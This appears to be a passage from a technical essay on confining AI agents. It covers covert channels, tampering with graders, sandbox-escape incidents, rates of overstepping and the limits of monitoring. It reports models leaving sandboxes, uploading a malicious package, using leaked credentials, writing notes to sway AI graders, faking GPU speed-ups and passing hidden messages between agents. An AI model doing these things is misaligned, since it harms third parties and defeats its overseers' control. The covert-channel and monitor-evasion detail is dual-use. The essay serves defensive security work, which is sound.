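Even if all these tests pass, information may still leak. Butler Lampson's *A Note on the Confinement Problem* (1973) describes the difficulty. Suppose a customer gives private figures to a tax program that someone else wrote. The customer wants to be sure that the program won't pass the figures to anyone else, even if its author designed it to leak them.

The program could save the figures in a file or send them in a message, and access rules can stop both. It could also hide them in output it is supposed to produce, such as the bill for its services. Or it could use something not meant to carry information at all, which Lampson called a covert channel. For example, the program could alternate between heavy and light use of the computer, and another program could read the pattern by measuring its own speed.

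Lampson also pointed out that a program with only read permission may still be able to send information. Some systems stop one program from writing a file while another is reading it, so a program that tries to write the file can tell whether the other has it open. The reading program can then signal by opening and closing the file. Linux lets programs lock many files that they can only read, so two sandboxes that share a read-only directory may have a similar channel.

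File names and sizes can also carry information. Landlock doesn't hide a file's size, so an agent that can't read a file may still learn something when another agent changes the file's length. Network services can carry information too, as the messages in directory names on OpenAI's package server did. OpenAI also found rare cases during training of agents without messaging tools communicating through other side channels, such as notes in web addresses that appeared on a shared index page. The contact often began when one agent left a note as a memory aid and others came across it.

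Timing channels are usually slow, but secrets can be short. If a receiver can distinguish a busy machine from an idle one once a second, the sender can pass one bit a second, and a 256-bit key takes a little over four minutes. Noise slows the channel without closing it. If the receiver misreads each bit with probability p, the most that can get through reliably is:

```text
capacity per reading = 1 + p·log₂(p) + (1 − p)·log₂(1 − p)   bits
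```

With one reading in ten wrong, this is about 0.53 bits, so the same key takes about eight minutes.

No allowlist can close all these channels, because an allowlist restricts access to files, hosts and devices but doesn't control timing. Every running program uses a processor and memory, and other programs on the same hardware may detect the effect. The order and timing of permitted actions also carry information. If the web shop's agent is allowed to fetch only ten fixed bug reports, the tracker's operator still sees which one it fetches and when.

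Lampson's strictest remedy was total isolation, in which a confined program calls nothing outside itself. His alternative was to make the program's visible behaviour follow a pattern the customer had set, even if this meant slowing it down or adding pointless disk activity. The first limits what the program can do and the second can waste computing resources, so operators more often reduce a channel's capacity by giving each agent its own machine or a fixed share of one, or by releasing results at set intervals.

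How much effort covert channels deserve depends on who could receive the signal. A channel through processor load is of little use on a laptop running no other untrusted program. It matters more on shared machines, especially if several agents run there and one of them has internet access. Ordinary routes deserve attention first, because an agent that can write text to a shared service doesn't need to signal through processor load.

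### Threats the documents exclude

Most sandbox designers acknowledge that they don't address every route described here. Wang and Zheng exclude kernel flaws and side channels, and they assume that the supervisor and the agent's runtime are trustworthy. gVisor relies on NVIDIA's updates to fix flaws in the GPU driver commands it permits. Anthropic says Claude Code's sandbox is not a complete isolation boundary. For example, it doesn't confine the macOS services that a user allows commands to contact. When Claude controls the screen, it works on the user's real desktop, where permission prompts for each application replace the sandbox.

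The container tests have exclusions too. Marchand and colleagues left out hardware side channels, hypervisor escapes and attempts to persuade the people running the system. Persuasion needs no technical flaw, because an agent can give its user a plausible reason to run a command outside the sandbox.

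## Whether confinement is enough for capable agents

An agent can do damage even when the sandbox perfectly enforces a profile that grants only the rights its task requires, because most tasks need some right that the agent could misuse. The agent repairing the web shop has to edit the shop's code. That right also lets it introduce a flaw into the checkout page, delete a colleague's unfinished work or rewrite the payment test so that it always passes. The kernel permits all of these changes because they are writes to a directory on the allowlist.

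Finer rules prevent some of this. The launcher can make the existing tests read-only and give the agent a separate directory for new ones, and a copy of the project kept elsewhere makes deletions easy to undo. A flaw in the code is harder to stop, because a correct payment function and a faulty one are both text in the same file, and only testing and review can distinguish them.

Services raise the same problem. CoSAI, an industry coalition for AI security, describes a gym agent whose rights specified which endpoint it could call but not whose reservation it could act on. The coalition recommends tying every action to a person, an operation, a resource and a condition. The web shop's agent could then refund one order, for the customer who placed it, while that customer's complaint is open, but it could still give a refund that the customer doesn't deserve.

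### False speed-ups in GPU code

An agent that optimises GPU code can tamper with its own test without leaving the sandbox. Suppose the agent's score for the shop's ranking function is the old running time divided by the new one. A simple test program loads the agent's function, times a call to it and compares the result with the correct answer, all in one process. Code can read and change nearly anything in its own process's memory, including the clock, the checking code and the correct answer. Landlock and seccomp don't help, because changing that memory requires no file access and often no system call.

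| How a false speed-up arises | Repair |
|---|---|
| The function returns before the GPU has finished, and the clock stops too early | Wait for all work on the GPU to finish before stopping the clock |
| The function returns a correct answer that the test left in memory | Compute the correct answer afterwards, in another process |
| The function repeats its answer from an earlier call | Use new inputs for every call |
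| The function alters the clock or the checking code | Keep both in another process |

In February 2025 the company Sakana AI announced a system that used language models to write CUDA kernels, and reported that some ran 10 to 100 times faster than ordinary PyTorch code. Outside users tried the kernels and found that one of the supposedly fast ones was about three times slower. Sakana AI then explained that its system had found a memory flaw in the evaluation code, which in a number of cases let it avoid the correctness check. This can happen without any intention to deceive, because a search that keeps whatever scores best will also keep a program that exploits a flaw in the scoring.

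A simple calculation catches the most extreme cases. If a function must read 2 gigabytes of data and the card's memory delivers 1,000 gigabytes a second, it needs at least 2 milliseconds. A reported time of 0.1 milliseconds must be wrong, unless the data was already in the card's much smaller cache.

Agents can also try to influence graders that are language models. According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), Claude Mythos Preview began writing notes to "the reviewer" in its code comments during training in February, even on tasks that mentioned no reviewer. It also added excessive caveats to exploit a reward for honesty. Anthropic discarded three days of training and resumed from an earlier version. Kovacs (2026), in *OpenAI Model Wrote Its Own Network Code to Get Around Sandbox Restrictions*, reports that an OpenAI model tried to trick AI graders with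 fake notes.

### Grading in a separate process

In the CUDA profile described earlier, the compiled program prints its own timings. This is good enough while the agent experiments, but a score that matters should come from a program the agent can't alter:

```text
grader, outside the sandbox:   choose new inputs and start a clock
worker, running agent's code:  read inputs, write outputs, exit
grader:                        stop the clock
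                               compute the correct answers and compare
```

The grader's clock also counts the time CUDA takes to start. If start-up takes s and each call takes t, then n calls take T(n) = s + n·t, so the grader can run the program twice and subtract:

```text
t = (T(2n) − T(n)) / n
```

If 100 calls take 900 milliseconds and 200 calls take 1,500, each call takes 6 milliseconds and start-up takes 300. Start-up time varies, so the grader should repeat both measurements. It should also use a different input for each call and check all the outputs, or the agent's code could save time by skipping some of them.

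The grader has to read the outputs as plain numbers, because loading some Python file formats can run code. Hiding some of the tests also helps, since an agent that can read every test can write a function that handles only those cases.

Running the grader in a separate process is less useful when the grader is a language model, because the model must read what the agent wrote and can be influenced by it. Removing comments and covering notes before grading takes away the easiest way to influence the model. Running the code and checking the results is better still, where the task allows it.

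### How often agents press against their limits

*Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports Anthropic's results from a deliberately weakened sandbox. Mythos 5.2 used credentials or files from outside the sandbox in 3.1% of scenarios, compared with 3.3% for Opus 5.5 and 39% for the older Mythos 5.

That is a large improvement, but 3.1% is still high for an agent that works all day. If each session carried that risk independently, the chance of at least one such act in a hundred sessions would be 1 − 0.969¹⁰⁰, or about 96%. The real risk may be far lower, because most sandboxes don't have deliberate weaknesses and a few unusual scenarios may account for most of the 3.1%. But the result may also understate the risk, because Mythos 5.2 said it suspected a test more often than other recent Claude models did, and it may behave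 better when it suspects one.

Other tests gave higher rates, partly because they tempted the models more strongly. In September 2026, Anthropic published an assessment of four incidents in which Claude models broke into real companies' systems during cybersecurity exercises. To study the behaviour, Anthropic built a simulated exercise that could be solved only by going outside the permitted targets. In a separate case, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) deliberately gave Mythos 5 internet access for an exercise. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) gives the number of runs in which the model exceeded its task and affected real people or organisations.

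| Test | Model | How often it overstepped |
|---|---|---|
| Weakened sandbox | Mythos 5 | 39% of scenarios |
| | Opus 5.5 | 3.3% |
| | Mythos 5.2 | 3.1% |
| Simulated exercise with no permitted solution | Mythos 5 | About 80% |
| | Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 | About 30% |
| AISI exercise with internet access | Mythos 5 | 9 of 43 runs (21%) |

These percentages don't show how often agents overstep in ordinary work. Anthropic also scanned about 481 million transcripts, mostly of tests and training, and found no other incident as severe as the four it already knew about. But most of those runs probably gave the model neither a reason nor an opportunity to leave its sandbox, so the tiny rate doesn't show how the models behave when they have both.

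In all four incidents, the prompt told the model that it had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the connection open. In the most worrying case, Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the main public source of Python software. Fifteen systems installed it, and the model used credentials leaked by one of them to enter a security company's database. The model repeatedly wrote that it was in a simulation, despite considerable evidence to the contrary. When Anthropic replayed parts of the run with stronger hints that the internet was real, the model still attacked, and it stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous.

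Opus 4.7 made a different mistake. It recognised that its target was a real company but assumed that attacking it was part of the exercise, because the company had the same name as the fictional target and was reachable from the exercise network. This matters to anyone who writes profiles, because the model treated the reachable set R as a list of what it was allowed to touch. It went ahead much less often in replays that included clues that nobody had authorised the attack.

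Anthropic now advises testers to state boundaries as instructions, such as "You should not access the internet", rather than as claims about the environment. A false claim gives the model a reason to doubt whatever it finds, while an instruction still applies if the sandbox fails to block something. Testers should also check that each exercise has a permitted solution.

Kovacs reports that an internal OpenAI model looked for another way to reach the internet after its sandbox's proxy failed.

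### Anthropic's internet cut-off

In August 2026, Anthropic made a sandbox without internet access the default for cybersecurity evaluations, allowing connections only to the model itself. It then found problems in other kinds of work too. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), published on October 9, describes four kinds of case:

- Claude used a basic software flaw to run commands on a server.
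- It submitted a sensitive form on a real website.
- It worked around a restriction to get data that required a token or a fee.
- It used link-shortening services to get around limits in its tool for fetching web pages.

Anthropic says the known cases had minimal real-world impact, although some involved US government websites.

*Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* (Southern, 2026) reports that Anthropic has cut live web access for its internal evaluations. *Anthropic desconecta de internet sus evaluaciones de IA* (Europa Press, 2026) reports that the cut covers all evaluations and will last until Anthropic can guarantee control of its agents. AISI has also stopped giving models internet access by default in its cybersecurity tests.

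Cutting off internet access is a sensible response for tests, where a false alarm about one website could otherwise become a real intrusion. Nobody has to predict which sites an agent might misuse. But an offline test shows less about how a model will behave once customers connect it to the internet. Stored pages can replace many live ones, but they can't reproduce a login, a payment or a form that someone will act on. The cut-off also can't protect customers whose agents need live access to do their work.

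### The argument from security engineering

Some engineers think these incidents require better sandboxes more than better models. Their argument has three parts:

1. The incidents came from mistakes that security engineers already knew how to avoid.
2. Companies can avoid those mistakes reliably.
3. If the boundary holds, the model's aims hardly matter.

There is good evidence for the first. Horatau points out that designers of modern browsers assume an attacker will eventually take over part of the sandbox, and plan to limit the damage. He thinks OpenAI didn't do this. The Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, calls the incident a normal accident and cites the Morris worm of 1988, a self-spreading program that disrupted much of the early internet. Anthropic believes its four incidents would not have happened if the environments had been offline as intended.

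OpenAI's agents also exploited unpublished flaws, which is the best objection to this part of the argument. The objection doesn't defeat the argument, because an engineer who expects unknown flaws would not have let every agent share one server with an internet connection.

Anthropic admits it had relied largely on one layer of defence, the configuration of the environment. If that layer fails in 1 run in 100, and a second, independent layer has the same failure rate, both fail in 1 run in 10,000. Anthropic's first search covered about 141,000 runs in which Claude might have had internet access during a cybersecurity evaluation. At those rates, one layer would fail in about 1,400 of these runs, and both would fail in about 14. But real layers tend to fail together, for instance when the person who configures both misunderstands what a task needs.

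Stronger isolation has limits too. *Using a VM to Contain an AI Agent* (Schneier, 2026) cites an August test by the security firm Trail of Bits in which OpenAI's GPT 5.6-Cyber repeatedly broke out of a virtual machine. The tester concluded that an off-the-shelf virtual machine has too many parts to attack, including harmless-looking features such as a display. This favors a microVM such as Firecracker, which leaves out most virtual devices but can still have flaws. iximiuz Labs' *Thoughts on OpenAI's accidental attack against Hugging Face* adds that agents are already very good at combining several flaws into one attack.

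A perfect sandbox would keep an agent away from other people's systems, but it wouldn't stop the agent from putting a flaw in the code it hands over. Companies face the same problem with employees and handle it through review, audits and backups. Those methods work less well when an agent produces code much faster than its reviewers can read it.

### The argument for sound aims

The opposing view is that a model must also be disposed to respect its limits. This too depends on three claims:

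1. Any profile that allows useful work will leave something open.
2. A capable agent will find the opening if it has a reason to look.
3. Training can make the agent leave the opening alone.

A September case supports the first claim. OpenAI paused training of its latest internal model after an agent used DNS to contact a remote chatbot, according to *Is sandboxing sufficient to contain rogue agents?* (Green, 2026). Both sides can cite this case, because security engineers have known for decades that DNS lookups can carry data, yet a company that had spent the summer tightening its networks still missed this channel.

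The best reply to the first claim is to grant the agent less access. In a timing run with no network and no writable files, an agent has little to attack besides the GPU driver and the kernel. This works for narrow jobs, but not for an agent that answers customers' email, which has to read text from strangers and send messages.

Horatau disputes the second claim, arguing that the behaviour came as much from the environment as from the model, since OpenAI had trained a model to find vulnerabilities, told it to be persistent and put it somewhere insecure. Anthropic similarly considers the behaviour in its four incidents unlikely in ordinary use, where nobody asks Claude to conduct a cyberattack. The environment matters, but so does the model, since Mythos 5 took severely harmful actions more than twice as often as Mythos 5.1 in the same simulated exercise.

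Anthropic has experimental evidence for the third claim. It deliberately trained a model on 80 of its own training environments that models could cheat. In simulated tests, the model broke out of its sandbox, attacked other systems and tampered with its own reward. The same model before this training, and several public Claude models, didn't misbehave to the same degree. Another language model simulated all the tool calls, so the result may not carry over fully to real systems. Still, it suggests that a badly protected grader can do lasting harm, because a model that learns to cheat its tests may become more likely to break other limits. When Anthropic froze changes to its training environments in April, it flagged more than 10% of them for problems such as cheating, broken tasks and misconfiguration.

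The main objection to relying on training is that nobody can yet measure its results well enough. Anthropic's pre-release tests did not reveal misalignment as severe as Mythos 5's. In the simulated exercise, the newer models took harmful actions only after stating that the environment was simulated, so it is unclear what they would do if they believed it was real. Alderson, in a blog post on AI safety and security, would call the problem largely solved only if there were a clear path to a 0% failure rate, at least in predictable circumstances. A kernel rule comes closer to that standard than training does, but only for the few things it covers.

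Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* divides risk into the chance of a failure and the damage it could do. Better training mainly reduces the chance, and a tighter sandbox profile mainly limits the damage. Between Mythos 5 and Mythos 5.2, the rate in the weakened sandbox fell by a factor of about 13. If a company responds by giving its agents access that lets them do 20 times as much damage, its expected loss goes up. Anthropic says it now routinely gives Claude enough access to take down an internal service, which it would have rejected outright a year earlier.

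### Green's warning about worms

Green, a cryptographer at Johns Hopkins University, says his post is mostly an attempt to referee other people's arguments. He criticises OpenAI for responding slowly to the message board and for leaving a known kernel flaw unpatched. These criticisms support the engineers' side.

Green also describes a danger that better isolation of each agent wouldn't remove. In a passage that Willison (2026) quotes, he observes that the instructions OpenAI's agents left for each other changed the recipients' behavior. He compares this to a worm, which needs a message that takes over an agent and an agent that will pass it on. Personal agents could spread such a message through email, Slack or shared documents. OpenAI's researchers have shown that models will pass on self-replicating instructions, though Green knows of no case outside a test.

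Each agent's profile could be correct in this scenario. An email assistant needs to read and send email, so no kernel rule would refuse anything. Whether the message spreads depends on how many other agents each hijacked agent contacts, m, and the chance that the message hijacks each one, q:

```text
m × q < 1:   the message tends to die out
m × q > 1:   the message can keep spreading
```

The injection tests described at the start give a rough sense of scale, although they used other kinds of attack. Attacks on GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded 19% of the time with full access, so the message could keep spreading if each hijacked agent contacted six others. With Codex's automated review on, the rate was 5.8%, and each hijacked agent would have to contact eighteen. Training and review lower q, while a profile can lower m, for example by letting the agent write only to approved recipients. An operator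 can also separate the stage that reads messages from the stage that sends them, but then the assistant can't simply forward what it has read.

### What monitoring adds

Monitoring can sometimes catch misuse that a profile permits. Docker's *17,600 Actions* recommends judging sequences of actions, because thousands of steps that each look plausible can add up to something far from the task. If the web shop's agent reads the customer database, compresses a file and then opens an unusual number of bug reports, the sequence is worth investigating even though the profile allows each step.

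Anthropic built a classifier that looks for attempts to probe or escape a test environment, or for unexpected internet access. It blocks the action before the tool runs, ends the task and alerts a person. When Anthropic tested its monitors on the three incidents it had studied in depth, the results differed:

| Monitor | Result |
|---|---|
| New monitors that block actions as they happen | Caught this behaviour reliably |
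| Claude Fable 5's cybersecurity classifiers | Would have blocked all three |
| Claude Code's auto-mode classifiers | Would have blocked two |
| Later review of the model's written reasoning | Would have missed Mythos 5's attack |

The last monitor failed because it accepted Mythos 5's reasoning that the environment was simulated, and so concluded that nobody was being harmed. An egress proxy log would have shown connections to public addresses regardless of what the model wrote. A model's reasoning is still useful to read, but training can make it less reliable. Anthropic found that a fraction of its training runs had accidentally rewarded or penalised the reasoning itself. It tries to avoid this because it could teach a model to hide its thinking. Anthropic also modified the classifier it uses during training so that models wouldn't learn to evade it.

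False alarms are the other difficulty. Suppose 10 of 100,000 sessions are harmful, and a monitor catches nine of them but also flags 1% of the harmless ones. A reviewer then gets about 1,000 false alarms and nine real ones. After a few days, the reviewer may start dismissing every alarm, much as users dismiss permission prompts. Anthropic found that its reviewers had wrongly dismissed some warnings about flawed training environments as false positives. A tight profile makes monitoring easier, because a request for an unlisted host is a clearer signal when the agent has been told which hosts are allowed and the task needs no others.

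Monitoring also depends on the sandbox. A monitor that checks tool calls can inspect the command that starts a program, but it may not detect anything the program does over the next hour. During that time, only the kernel and the proxy limit the program. The agent must not be able to change the monitor or its logs, or to access the monitor's credentials, which OpenAI's agents were able to read in July.

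Reviews can find an incident months after it happened. Anthropic discovered one of its four incidents, from January 2026, about seven months later because its first search had missed a set of transcripts. Blocking the connection would have prevented the intrusion whether or not anyone read the log.
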